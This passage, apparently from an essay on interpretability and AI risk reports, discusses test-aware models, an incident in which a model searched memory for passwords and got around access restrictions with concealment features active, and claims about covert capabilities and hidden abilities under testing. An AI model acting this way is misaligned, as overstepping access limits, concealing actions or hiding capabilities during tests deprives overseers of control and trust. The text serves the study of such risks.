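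METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the tests were, given that the model might recognise when it was being tested. Interpretability can help with this problem. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test and found that it then behaved worse in some cases. Nanda's talk cited this work as a success for simple methods. The technique makes a behavioural test more informative without requiring a complete list of features.

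Anthropic also uses interpretability to examine bad behaviour it has already noticed. During tests of Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, the model sometimes searched the computer's memory for passwords and got around access restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of these incidents, describes how researchers used dictionary learning to examine the model's internal activity during them. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active.

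Checking when concealment features are active is more useful than counting them. It isn't surprising for a model that can follow a crime novel to have a concealment feature, but if that feature is active while the model gets around a restriction, this is evidence about what the model is doing. The evidence covers only known incidents, so researchers can't use it to work out how many others they have missed.

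Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers models up to July, makes eight claims in its section on misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight. Others are that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment in particular contexts is low. None of the eight claims is that the models lack a particular feature or circuit.

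In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the evidence for the first claim comes from tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing out their steps and at hiding their actions. A model that recognised the tests could have hidden its abilities. Mowshowitz found some reassurance on this point in evidence from NLAs, tools that turn a model's activations into written explanations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that these explanations may describe thoughts the model did not have, and that researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced them. The explanations can therefore suggest problems to check for, but they are weaker evidence that no problems exist.

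Anthropic was less confident in the claim about particular contexts than in the claim about many situations. Mowshowitz found the arguments for the claim about particular contexts weak and mostly based on experience. Enumerative safety was meant to exclude misalignment in particular contexts. The report's definition of misalignment refers to what a reasonable person would think if they fully understood the situation, perhaps with "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

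METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the report, so they did not examine the models themselves.

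The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, and little is ready to replace it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in September that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to pass them.
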